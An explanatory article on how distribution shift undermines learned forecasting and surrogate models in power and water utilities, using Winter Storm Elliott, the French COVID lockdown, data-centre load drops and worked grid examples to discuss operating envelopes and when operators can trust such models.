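# Learned models in critical infrastructure: validity under changing conditions and how operators can decide when to trust them

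## Learned models in utility control rooms and what distribution shift means

A learned model is a computer model that derives its rule for turning inputs into outputs from past data, rather than from physics or an operating manual. Engineers choose its general form, and a fitting program sets the details. Electricity, water and gas companies use such models to forecast demand, predict solar and wind output, screen for faults and identify equipment that is likely to fail. The models are fast and often accurate, but their measured accuracy applies to the conditions that produced their data. A utility also has to run its network during a record heat wave, with a broken sensor, or in the week after a huge new customer connects. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions behind the training data and the conditions in which the model is used.

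### What operators use the models for

CIGRE, an international association of power-grid engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries between late 2022 and early 2023, including 58 system operators. In the resulting technical brochure, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a working group selected five uses based on their maturity and the industry's interest: forecasting renewable output, judging whether the grid would ride through a sudden disturbance, sorting alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and keeping lines from overloading.

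Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) now forecasts solar generation with a tool called Quartz Solar, which combines satellite images and weather data to predict output up to 36 hours ahead and updates its forecast every minute. According to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*, the tool is a full part of control-room operations and informs decisions on how much spare generation to hold in reserve. These forecasts matter because solar can supply a large share of Britain's electricity. On 8 July 2025 solar output peaked at 14,023 MW, 40% of the country's electricity at that moment.

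Published figures for the tool's accuracy differ. Open Climate Fix, the non-profit that developed it, announced in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) that the tool is 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's earlier tools and has halved large errors. The Energy Networks Association reports a 20% cut in mean absolute error, the average size of the forecast errors, on the project's official page. An error 2.8 times smaller would be a cut of about 64%, so the two figures presumably use different baselines. The claim about large errors matters most for a control room, but Open Climate Fix does not define "large".

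The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load, with about 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers. Its August 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, describes two learned forecasting tools in service. One predicts how much energy the state's grid batteries hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are very big customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, that can cut their use at short notice. Both tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with a new forecast every hour. Each tool averages the forecasts of seven kinds of model. ERCOT adds a separate neural network for some extreme weather, presumably because it doubts that the everyday models suit such days.

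A third tool, a learned detector for ERCOT's real-time market, is still in development. Most price anomalies in that market come from wrong input data in the program that dispatches generators, and the current rule-based check can miss some problems for more than six months. ERCOT wants the detector to find them sooner.

ERCOT's list of possible future uses is much longer, though it calls its assessment of them preliminary. Models might forecast generator breakdowns, predict how customers respond to prices, or flag measurements that are unusual for their source. Another model could learn which weather patterns tend to cause errors in the forecast of net load (demand minus wind and solar output) and warn operators when such weather approaches. ERCOT names several obstacles: much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, few of its staff are trained to build these models, and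 the grid changes fast enough that the models need continual tuning.

Some deployments are well outside the control room. PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, uses a tool called HyperQ to review applications from generators that want to connect, for example by checking their proof that they control the site. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for the same kind of connection planning. According to *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026), utilities in New York use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The state regulator has decided to require reports on such uses twice a year.

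### Models that advise and models that act

Nearly all of these models are advising models, which give a person a number or a warning and leave the decision to them. An acting model changes equipment settings itself. After a company summit on AI in October 2026, PJM's chief strategy officer wrote, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," and added that the operator's discretion mattered more than ever (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). Water companies in the United States mostly take the same position. The models now entering treatment plants inform the operators, who still run the plants, according to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*.

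The exceptions also come from water. Rockwell Automation, a supplier, says the water agency EMWD piloted its system at the San Jacinto Valley plant, where it adjusts the aeration controls as conditions change, with minimal staff intervention. A newer product, RLTune, works on top of a plant's existing controls. It learns from a year or two of operating records and then keeps adapting to the results of its own adjustments, according to the vendor's chief executive in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. Both accounts come from vendors, so they are weak evidence of how such systems behave under abnormal conditions.

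Having a person review a model's output allows time for a check, but the model can still cause harm. If a solar forecast is 2,000 MW too high and the control room holds too little reserve as a result, the shortage is the same whether a human or a program ordered the reserve. The human may also have little other information to rely on. CIGRE raised the concern, borrowed from finance, that people who rely on these tools gradually lose their own understanding of the system.

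### The calculations behind a power grid

Control room operators monitor their networks through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, which collect measurements from substations, pumps and valves, typically every few seconds, and send commands back to them. Many learned models take their inputs from SCADA, so gaps and errors in its data also appear in the models' inputs.

Operators cannot tell from measurements alone what would happen under a different arrangement, so engineers calculate the power flow, which is the set of voltages and line loadings that result from a given generation, demand and network layout. The calculation is necessary because electricity divides among all the available paths, and operators cannot send it down a line of their choice. In a simple example, three substations, A, B and C, are joined in a triangle by identical lines that can each carry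 70 MW. Customers at C need 90 MW, and a cheap generator at A supplies all of it. The route through B is twice as long as the direct line, so it carries half as much. Ignoring losses, the direct line carries 60 MW and the route through B carries 30 MW.

Optimal power flow (OPF) finds the cheapest generator settings that keep the network within its limits. In the triangle, all 90 MW would come from the cheap generator, since neither path would carry more than 70 MW. AC-OPF uses the full equations, including voltages. DC-OPF uses a linear approximation, which is quicker to solve but leaves out voltage limits and usually losses.

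If the direct line fails, all 90 MW moves to the route through B and overloads it. Grid operators guard against this with N-1 security, the requirement that the grid stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Each possible loss is called a contingency. Under this requirement, A can supply only 70 MW to the triangle, and a more expensive generator at C has to supply the remaining 20 MW.

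A real grid has thousands of components, and each contingency needs its own power flow. ERCOT has to limit the scope of its real-time studies because an OPF that respects contingencies is so slow, and it lists machine learning as a possible way to speed up the work. A fast approximate model that replaces a slower calculation is called a surrogate. A surrogate with a small error can still give an unsafe answer. In the triangle example, a surrogate that proposed 75 MW from A would be off by only 7%, but the failure of one line would still overload another.

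### How a model learns and what its test score covers

Suppose a utility wants to forecast tomorrow's demand. Each past hour provides one example, made up of inputs x, such as the temperature, the hour and the day of the week, and an outcome y, the demand that followed. Engineers choose a type of formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A program usually starts with some parameter values, compares the resulting forecasts with the recorded outcomes, and adjusts the values to reduce the average gap, repeating this until the gap stops shrinking. This procedure fits the formula to the examples, but it doesn't ensure accurate forecasts at temperatures that appear in none of them.

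A flexible model can nearly memorise its examples, so engineers hold back some of the data and test the model on that. ERCOT splits its records into training and test data in time order. This resembles real use better than a random split, because a forecasting model in use can't train on data from after the hour it must predict.

The data as a whole can be described by P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), where P(x) is how often each combination of inputs occurs and P(y|x) is how likely each outcome is given those inputs. A test score estimates the model's average error when both are the same as in the test data. If either changes, the score is still valid for the old conditions but doesn't guarantee how the model will perform under the new ones.

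Frequent retraining helps with some kinds of distribution shift. ERCOT's two forecasting tools retrain at the start of every day on the previous 240 hours, so they can adjust to gradual changes, such as new batteries joining the grid. But that window covers only ten evenings, and in a mild spell none of them is very hot or very cold.

### Covariate, concept and feedback shift

In covariate shift, P(x) changes because the inputs arrive in new ranges or proportions, but P(y|x) stays the same because the outcome depends on those inputs as before. Suppose a demand model's training data stop at 36°C and the city then reaches 41°C. People use their air conditioners as they always would at 41°C, but the model has no data for that temperature. A straight-line model extends the slope it learned and may forecast too much, because demand levels off once every air conditioner is running at full power.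 A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, treats 41°C like the hottest days in its training data and may forecast too little. Inputs like this, which the training data represent poorly or not at all, are called out-of-distribution.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. For example, thousands of households in a district might install rooftop solar panels over two years. A clear Tuesday in April at 18°C would still look like those in the training data, but the district would draw far less power from the grid at noon. Inspecting the inputs would not reveal the problem, because they are ordinary; the utility would find out when the metered demand came in. Whether this counts as concept shift depends on what the model takes as input. If the engineers had included installed rooftop capacity in x, the same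 change would have shown up as an unfamiliar input, and so as covariate shift.

Feedback shift comes from acting on the model's own advice, and it can change P(x), P(y|x) or both. Suppose a water company's model ranks districts by the risk of burst pipes, and the company lowers the water pressure in the worst ones. Fewer pipes burst there, so the model's correct warnings look like false alarms in the records. If the company retrains the model on those records and leaves out the pressure change, the model learns that old cast-iron pipe seldom bursts. It will then rank those districts as safe, and the company may restore the pressure.

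Real episodes often mix these kinds, since a severe winter storm can bring unfamiliar temperatures and change how customers behave at the same time.

### Why a good average is not enough

Even without any shift, an average can hide the hours that matter. Suppose a demand model errs by 2% in 99% of hours and by 20% in the remaining 1%. Its average error is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% = 2.18%.

If a model's error is 2% in 99% of hours and 20% in the other 1%, its average error is about 2.2%, which barely reflects the bad hours. Those hours add up to about 88 a year, and on a system with 10,000 MW of demand the error during them is 2,000 MW, against 200 MW the rest of the time. A model with a 2.3% error in every hour would have a worse average, although its error in the bad hours would be almost nine times smaller. Rare hours also tend to come together, in one storm or one cold week, so a test period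 of several months may contain none of them, and the first model's measured error would then be only 2%.

ERCOT's own figures show a milder version of this. In a week ERCOT describes as typical, its forecast of large flexible loads had an average error of 6.62%. Between 4 and 7 in the evening the error was 16.01%, or about 449 MW, which implies an average near 5.3% for the other 21 hours. Those three hours, an eighth of the day, accounted for roughly 30% of the total error in megawatts. ERCOT gives no cause. The battery forecast was more accurate in those evening hours, with an error of 4.32%, than over the whole week, when it was 6.23%. One week is a small sample, but it shows that a single accuracy figure for a model can be a poor guide to its accuracy at a particular time of day.

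At four in the afternoon, an operator has a forecast for six o'clock and must settle the evening's reserve before then. The model's test score measures its average error over all the inputs in the test data, but the operator needs to know how far off the model is likely to be for the current inputs, given the current state of the network, customers and sensors. The operator can't yet compare the forecast with the outcome, so must judge whether the information available at four is good enough grounds for relying on it.

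## How operating conditions come to differ from the training data

Weather, customers, equipment and network layout can all come to differ from the conditions in a model's training data. A winter storm is the case with the fullest public record, because US regulators investigated it and several grid operators explained their forecasts.

### Extreme weather: Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the central and eastern United States between 21 and 26 December 2022. The temperature in Chattanooga, Tennessee, fell from 49°F to 7°F (9°C to −14°C). Power plants froze or ran short of gas, and several grid operators in the south-east had to cut off customers to keep the grid stable. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) jointly investigated these events with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids.

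FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) compares the peak demand of 23 and 24 December with the forecasts that eight grid operators had made one to four days ahead. Only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, although many of the operators normally aim for 3% or less.

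Most of the eight operators' models were trained on three years of past demand. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) gives the clearest description of such models. PJM trains several models on three years of data and takes a weighted average of their forecasts, which staff then adjust to produce the published forecast. On 22 December, staff raised the forecast for the next day's peak from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW, an adjustment in the right direction but much too small.

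S&P Global (2023) gathered figures from other operators, including MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. The shortfalls below are shares of actual demand.

| Operator and day | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Shortfall | Source of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, 23 December | 126,968 MW | 136,010 MW | 6.6% | Learned models, adjusted by staff |
| PJM, 24 December | 121,723 MW | 131,113 MW | 7.2% | Learned models, adjusted by staff |
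| MISO, 23 December | 100,033 MW | 105,916 MW | 5.6% | Model trained on historical data |
| ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 MW | 73,658 MW | 8.0% | Commercial software, type of model unclear |

(A PJM spokesperson had earlier put the 23 December peak at roughly 140,500 MW. The table uses PJM's later figure.)

PJM's training data ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022 and contained no cold as severe as this storm's. MISO found no December day in its records with temperatures close to those expected for 23 December. This was largely covariate shift. Heat pumps help to explain why the cold raised demand so much. In severe cold they rely on electric resistance heating, and a home's hourly demand at −10°F (−23°C) can be up to four times its demand at freezing point. Customers' equipment already behaved this way before the storm, but a model fitted to milder days had data only from the range where demand rises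 more slowly as the temperature falls. PJM also looked for concept shift from households switching to electric heating, and found no change large enough to explain the error.

Wrong weather forecasts were part of the problem. To test how large a part, some operators ran "backcasts" that gave their models the temperatures that had actually occurred, but the demand forecasts were still wrong.

The holidays made demand even harder to forecast. Holidays usually lower demand, and PJM's forecasters had spent recent years correcting a tendency to forecast too much at that time of year. Few past holidays had been very cold, so the models had almost no examples of holiday demand in severe cold. When demand ran below the forecast early on 23 December, the forecasting team attributed this to the holiday and assumed that the effect would last into the next day. Demand then climbed all day as the cold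 arrived, and even the lowest demand on 24 December was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years. The first few hours of measurements had made the forecast look too high, even though comparing forecasts with incoming measurements is the obvious way to notice a shift.

ERCOT's error had a different mix of causes. ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) explains that the weather forecasts misjudged the timing and intensity of the cold front. ERCOT had also upgraded its main forecasting system on 6 December, after which the system subtracted the holiday effect twice. Staff found the problem in the days before the storm and relied on other forecasts, but the backup system's models could use only one weather provider. The system's supplier, Itron, told S&P Global that its software was not at fault. Whether or not the software was at fault,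 an 8% error during unusual weather does not by itself show that a learned relation failed.

New England's grid operator forecast its peak accurately. Its spokesperson could not give a specific reason, but suggested that temperatures there had been closer to normal, so the software had more historical data to draw on, and that fewer homes there use electric heating. This fits the missing-data explanation, though it is only one region.

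Unavailable generation contributed more to the emergency than the demand errors did. PJM went into 23 December with about 158,000 MW of generating capacity for a forecast peak of 127,000 MW. The forecast error used up about 9,000 MW of that 31,000 MW margin. By the next morning about 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable. PJM avoided cutting off customers, but only with emergency measures.

### Changed behaviour: the French lockdown

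Winter Storm Elliott was over within a week, but the COVID-19 lockdowns of spring 2020 changed electricity demand for months, long enough for forecasters to adapt their models and for researchers to measure the benefit. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) adapted models of French national demand and measured the benefit in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. All three worked for the research arm of EDF, the country's main electricity provider.

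They started with a generalised additive model, the kind EDF mainly uses. It adds up separate effects for temperature, time of year, day of the week, and demand one day and one week earlier. They fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019. The average error was 1.39% in the months before the lockdown and 4.83% in its first month. EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

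The lockdown caused concept shift. On a mild Tuesday in late March, the weather and calendar inputs were normal, but offices and shops were closed and demand was lower. The previous day's demand was also an input, but it did not correct the forecast within a day or two, because the model had learned how demand usually changes from one day to the next, such as the rise from Sunday to Monday. Under lockdown, demand every day was much like a Saturday's, and the model kept forecasting too much.

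Obst and colleagues tried several ways to adapt the model. In the most accurate single method, they kept the shape of each effect f and let its multiplier θ change over time:

forecast = θ₀ + θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + … 

A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that change, updates the multipliers after each new measurement:

new θ = old θ + gain × (actual demand − forecast demand)

Each multiplier has its own gain. With a large gain, a multiplier follows real changes quickly but also reacts to random noise. The filter sets the gain partly from an assumption about how fast the multipliers can drift. In one version the researchers also specified a break at the start of the lockdown, so that the filter would learn much faster from the days that followed. The table gives average percentage errors.

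| Method | 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April 2020 | 16 April to 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The lockdown added 3.44 percentage points to the original model's error in the first month. The ordinary filter removed about a third of that increase, and the filter with the break removed about three-fifths, so much of the gain came from a person supplying the date of the change. The best combination still had about twice its normal error that month.

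Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers also tried transferring the change in Italian demand to the French model. On the first two days, before there were any French data to learn from, this cut the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the transferred correction had an average error of 6.09%, almost twice that of the model with no adaptation. Combining the correction with fine-tuning on French data reduced the average error to 1.72%.

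All these figures are somewhat better than a forecaster would have achieved at the time, because the researchers used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which add their own error.

### Changed equipment: rooftop solar and data centres

Rooftop solar spreads gradually, unlike a lockdown, which starts on a particular date. PJM lists data centres, new kinds of appliance and solar panels behind customers' meters as reasons the relationship between temperature and electricity demand can change. It monitors demand patterns and retrains its models when needed, but it gives no figure for the errors these changes cause.

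A hypothetical district uses 100 MW at noon in mild weather, and its forecasting model has learned this from temperature and time of day. Residents then install rooftop solar panels that produce 25 MW at noon under a clear sky and 5 MW under cloud, so the district draws 75 MW from the grid on clear days and 95 MW on cloudy ones. A forecast of 100 MW is now 33% too high on clear days and 5% too high on cloudy ones. If the two kinds of day are equally common, retraining on the new data would move the forecast to about 85 MW, which is too high on clear days and too low on cloudy ones. Adding installed rooftop capacity to the inputs would not be enough, because the panels' output also depends on sunlight. Until the model has both inputs, the utility will mostly see errors that grow around midday and shrink after dark.

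Large data centres can also change demand within seconds. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* describes a fault on a 230 kV transmission line during which about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared in one area, all of it from data centres and similar customers. The data centres' own protection systems had responded to the disturbance; the utility's equipment had not disconnected them. Voltage then rose to 1.07 times its nominal value because demand had fallen so suddenly. Lauby (2026), in *NERC Large Load Actions*, dates the incident to July 2024.

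Utility Dive reports that NERC identified multiple unexpected reductions of 1,000 MW or more, most of them in 2024 and 2025. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at the highest of its three levels. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the alert requires grid companies to take seven actions, because demand from these customers can fall or oscillate too quickly for operators to respond. NERC had found that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these customers. The alert contrasts this with the industry's "robust historical experience" with traditional demand, as quoted in Industrial Info's *NERC Issues Heightened Alert Over Data Center Loads on US Power System*.

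The implications for learned models are inferred, since these incidents are direct evidence only about data centres. A model that screens faults for danger may have learned from older records that demand stays roughly the same after a brief voltage dip. Where data centres have moved in, the same dip might now remove 1,500 MW of demand. This is concept shift, unless the model's inputs include the data centres and their protection settings. Retraining would be hard because there are only a few such events to learn from.

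Ordinary demand records may not show the problem. If 1,500 MW disappeared for ten minutes and then returned, the average demand for that hour would fall by only 250 MW, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a normal error. So it makes sense that the alert covers measuring instruments as well as models.

### Changed network layout

Removing a power line can change the correct answer even when every input to the calculation stays the same. In the triangle of substations described earlier, a surrogate trained on the intact network would learn that the route through B carries a third of the power A sends, or 30 MW out of 90 MW. If the direct line fails, that route has to carry all 90 MW, which exceeds its 70 MW limit. The surrogate still predicts a safe 30 MW because generation at A and demand at C are unchanged.

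The same thing happens in the full equations. For each substation j, they relate the power entering the network there to the voltages v:

pⱼ + i qⱼ = vⱼ Σₖ Y*ⱼₖ v*ₖ

Here p and q are the active and reactive parts of the power, i is the imaginary unit and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate. The matrix Y records how strongly each pair of substations is connected. Solving the equations turns a set of inputs into voltages and other outputs. Removing a line changes some entries of Y, and so changes the rule that relates inputs to outputs. Jolotia and Pareek (2026) call this operator shift in *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*. In the terms used here it is concept shift, at least for a surrogate that does not receive the layout as an input.

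After a line outage, the error of such surrogates often grows by a factor of 10 to 100. Jolotia and Pareek tested a graph neural network, a type of model that takes the grid's connections as input, and its accuracy fell by about as much, even though its input included the new layout. The training data had no examples of the grid without that line, so the new layout was itself out-of-distribution. Training on every possible layout quickly becomes impractical, since a grid with 400 lines has 400 layouts with one line missing and 79,800 with two missing.

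One solution is for the surrogate to predict how far each output lies from its usual value, in units of its usual spread, rather than predicting megawatts or volts directly. After an outage, a conventional solver calculates a few hundred cases on the new grid layout to find the new usual values and spreads. The surrogate's predictions can then be converted back to physical units without retraining it.

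In the triangle, suppose demand at C averages 90 MW with a standard deviation of 9 MW. The flow through B then averages 30 MW with a standard deviation of 3 MW. When demand is 99 MW, the surrogate predicts "one standard deviation above average", which converts to 33 MW. With the direct line out, the flow through B averages 90 MW with a standard deviation of 9 MW. The same prediction now converts to 99 MW, which is correct.

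Real networks have many outputs that vary together, so the method uses the full vector of averages μ and the covariance matrix Σ:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (y − μ)

where y holds the physical outputs and z is what the surrogate predicts. The correction is exact in the triangle because its flows are simply proportional to demand. In the nonlinear AC equations it is an approximation.

Jolotia and Pareek tested the method on standard networks with 30, 118 and 300 substations, with one or two lines removed. Overall error was 6 to 28 times smaller than for a surrogate left unchanged. The method was at least as accurate as retraining at large scale and adapted 21 to 34 times faster. Since the outages had often multiplied the original errors by 10 to 100, some corrected surrogates may still be less accurate than they were on the intact network. The method also needs a few hundred conventional solutions for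 each new layout, so it saves time only when an operator has many more cases to calculate. A control room usually learns of a line outage at once from SCADA, so this shift is much easier to notice than the growth of rooftop solar.

### Water networks: a leak that looks normal

Many water utilities look for leaks by measuring the flow into a district in the early morning, when customers use little water and leaks make up a larger share of the flow. A learned detector estimates the normal night flow and raises an alarm when the measured flow is well above it.

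In an invented district, normal night flow is 5.0 litres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The detector raises an alarm at 6.2 litres per second, three standard deviations above normal. A bottling plant then starts a night shift that uses 1.5 litres per second, raising the flow to 6.5. The alarm sounds every night, and crews find no leak. The utility retrains the detector on the new data, so 6.5 becomes normal and the alarm level rises to 7.7.

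Some months later the plant ends its night shift, and a pipe in the district begins to leak at 1.5 litres per second. The flow is again 6.5 litres per second, so the detector raises no alarm, although the original version would have caught the leak. The district loses about 130 cubic metres of water a day. This is concept shift, because the reading that resulted from factory use in spring results from a leak in autumn. The remedy is to meter the plant separately and subtract its use before looking for leaks. Further retraining would eventually reset the detector's normal flow to 5.0 litres per second, but only if the leak did not start first.

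### Errors that point the same way

In both the storm and the lockdown, most forecasts were wrong in the same direction. Averaging several models is a common protection against error, but it works poorly when they all lack the same data. PJM's models were all trained on the same three winters. In France the combination did better partly because it included a crude rule that treated every day as a Saturday. The rule's error in the first month was 6.09%, higher than the original model's, but it forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much. Including it cut the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

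Neighbouring grids are also less able to help one another when their forecasts share the same error. During Winter Storm Elliott, demand in the US part of the eastern grid rose by 132,000 MW in 14 hours. Operators that would normally have sold power to a neighbour were short themselves, and most of them had expected lower demand.

It is hard to say how common such failures are, because utilities rarely publish a model's errors when nothing went visibly wrong. Regulators investigated Elliott because customers lost power. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for FERC and the Texas utility regulator, told S&P Global that there is no industry standard for forecast accuracy. She also objected to the usual practice of judging forecasts by their average error, arguing that the individual misses are what matter.

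Even the Elliott figures don't isolate the model's error, because they also include errors in the weather forecast and the manual adjustments some operators made. To separate these, a utility would need to keep the model's original output, the weather forecast it used and a record of each manual change. It could then rerun the model with the actual weather and see how much of the error remained.

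## Defining the use and the limits within which a model is valid

In its review of Winter Storm Elliott, PJM found that its training data included almost no very cold holidays. A utility can look for such gaps before it relies on a model, but it first has to write down what it will use the model for. The same demand forecast may be good enough to plan next month's maintenance but too uncertain to set tonight's reserve.

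### Stating the decision and the harm from errors

In *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey learned models used in place of numerical solvers for physical equations. They call a statement of a model's use and limits a "workflow contract". It covers the variations the model may encounter, the physical properties its output must preserve, and practical needs such as speed, warning signals and a fallback. They warn that if a specification omits some of this, the average training error can look fine and the model can still fail abruptly in use.

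For the operator who has to settle the evening's reserve at four o'clock, a statement might look like this (the utility is invented).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | How much reserve to hold for the 6 p.m. peak |
| Harm if the forecast is too low | Reserve runs short, and the operator may have to cut off customers |
| Harm if the forecast is too high | The utility pays for generators it does not need |
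| Time to check | 30 minutes, because reserve orders close at 4:30 |
| Fallback | Demand on the last similar day, corrected for temperature, plus 500 MW of extra reserve |
| Simpler method to beat | The same similar-day forecast, without the extra reserve |

The two kinds of error do very different harm, but an average error counts them equally. Recording them separately also helps the utility set cost thresholds for rejecting a forecast later. For an OPF surrogate, the harmful error is a violated limit. *LUMINA* (2026), a study of AC-OPF surrogates, notes that even occasional violations may trip protective equipment or force operators to discard the answer and return to a slower conventional method. Operators need enough time to run that method. If a decision is due in five minutes and the conventional solver takes four, the operator has one minute to reject the surrogate's answer.

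The utility should compare the learned model with the simpler method separately for the days when a shortage is most likely, since the model may do better on average but worse on those days. If it does, the utility could reasonably use the model only on ordinary days.

### A maintenance example without operating conditions

In 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the national cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, published guidance with seven partner agencies on using AI in systems that control physical equipment. They advise operators to consider whether an established method would meet the need before turning to AI. They also include a fictional example in which an organisation wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The organisation aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. It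 also requires false alarms to be rare and data traffic to stay below 80% of network bandwidth.

This is more specific than many business cases, but the only harm it covers is replacing equipment too early. It sets no limit on missed failures, even though the purpose of the system is to catch them. It also doesn't specify operating conditions. A generator that runs steadily for months produces different vibration and temperature readings from one that starts and stops every day, and readings can change again after an overhaul. If failures cause 400 hours of downtime a year, 40 of them in heat waves, a model could meet the 25% target by preventing 100 of the other 360 hours while missing every heat-wave failure.

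The definition of "rare" also needs a number. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies tell operators to learn in which states a system fails and to compare its false alarms with the base rate of true ones. Suppose a company checks 100 generators every month for a year, and six of the 1,200 checks fall in the month before a failure. A model that catches five of those six and wrongly flags 2% of the other checks would produce five true alarms and about 24 false ones.

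A fuller requirement might be that the model must warn of nine in ten bearing failures at least 30 days ahead, with at most one false alarm per generator every two years. This would apply when the generator is running at 50 to 100% of full load, at least 500 hours after an overhaul, with all vibration sensors reporting.

### Ranking uses by consequence and time to check

A utility with many models can't examine them all equally closely. NASA's standard for engineering simulations addresses the same problem by matching the effort to the risk (NASA, 2024). Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* describes three levels, based on how much the model influences a decision and how that decision could affect people, equipment, finances and the mission. A project must apply the standard at the red level and may choose to at the yellow level.

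For infrastructure, it makes sense to also consider how much time operators have to check a model's output. They have weeks to check a ranking of water pipes for inspection, and a wrong ranking usually leads to one wasted visit. They have hours to check a day-ahead demand forecast, but a large error can contribute to a shortage. They have minutes to check contingency screening, and a missed danger may stay hidden because engineers study only the cases the model has flagged. They have the least time when a model adjusts controls directly, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them. Models need the strictest evidence when errors could cause severe harm and there is little time to catch them.

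*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing published by the International Society of Automation, ranks uses by function instead. It recommends restricting AI that affects supply and demand balancing, grid reliability coordination, or safety-related functions in nuclear plants, and assessing other uses in these sectors individually. Read literally, the restriction would cover the demand forecasts that ERCOT and PJM already use, so function alone seems too coarse a test.

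The briefing mainly warns about generative AI, whose answers can vary for the same input. It would allow such systems in high-consequence control only where a human "command broker" makes the final decision. It objects less to deterministic machine learning, which always gives the same output for the same input. But determinism does not protect against distribution shift. A surrogate trained on the intact triangle of substations will predict the same wrong 30 MW every time the direct line is out.

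### Writing the operating envelope

An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions under which a model has been shown to be fit for a given use. Physics-based simulations need one too. During the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, engineers used a program called Crater to assess the damage from a piece of foam that had struck the wing. Crater gave cautious predictions within its validated limits, but the foam was far larger than the objects used to test it. One aim of NASA's standard is to make any violation of a model's limits clear to decision-makers and give them easy access to a summary of those limits.

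For the invented utility's evening forecast, the summary could fit on half a page.

| Variable | Range with evidence | Limits on combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | −8 to 36°C | Below 0°C on working days only |
| Demand | 4,000 to 9,500 MW | Above 9,000 MW in summer only |
| Network layout | Normal supply area | No districts switched to a neighbouring network |
| Equipment in service | Up to 1,500 MW of rooftop solar and 400 MW of data centres | Solar above 1,200 MW only with live sunlight data |
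| Sensor availability | At least five of six weather stations | All six stations below 0°C |

The middle column can't just repeat the lowest and highest values in the training data, because a single hour of data at −12°C would extend the training range to −12°C without showing that the model works there.

Sometimes the training data must cover more than the envelope. *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (Rahman and Kekatos, 2026) defines an envelope for a synthetic Texas grid with 6,717 connection points, using 200 representative scenarios from a year of operation to set limits on voltages, line flows, and the power entering or leaving at each point. The surrogate is trained only on the intact network. To find the effect of losing a line, the method adds imaginary power at one end of the line, removes the same amount at the other, and repeats the calculation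 until the imaginary power matches the flow on the line. The two then cancel, and the rest of the network behaves as if the line were gone.

In the triangle, where A sends 90 MW to C, the direct line carries two-thirds of whatever A sends. Each step adds the line's latest flow to the original 90 MW, so the flow rises from 60 MW to ⅔ × (90 + 60) = 100 MW, then to ⅔ × (90 + 100) ≈ 127 MW, and eventually to 180 MW. The surrogate's input from A is then 270 MW, of which 90 MW goes through B, which is the correct flow for the broken network. So an operator who wants to study transfers of up to 90 MW needs a surrogate that is accurate up to 270 MW. For the Texas grid, Rahman and Kekatos calculated how far the limits had to widen and drew 120,000 training scenarios from the larger region.

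### Why separate ranges fail in both directions

Suppose an envelope has ten independent variables, and the range for each covers the central 95% of its training values. The probability that an ordinary hour falls inside all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The envelope therefore rejects about 40% of ordinary hours. Real variables are related, so the accepted share could be anywhere from 50%, if no two variables are out of range at the same time, to 95%, if all of them always go out of range together. To accept 95% of hours with ten independent variables, each range would have to cover about 99.5% of values. In three years of hourly data, that leaves about 67 hours beyond each end of a range, so one cold spell of less than three days could determine the lower temperature limit.

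Wider input ranges allow more combinations that are missing from the training data. If a model has ten input variables and an engineer divides each into five bands, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Three years of hourly data contain 26,280 records, which can fill at most 0.27% of them. Many of the empty combinations are impossible, such as strong sunshine at midnight, but others just haven't happened yet.

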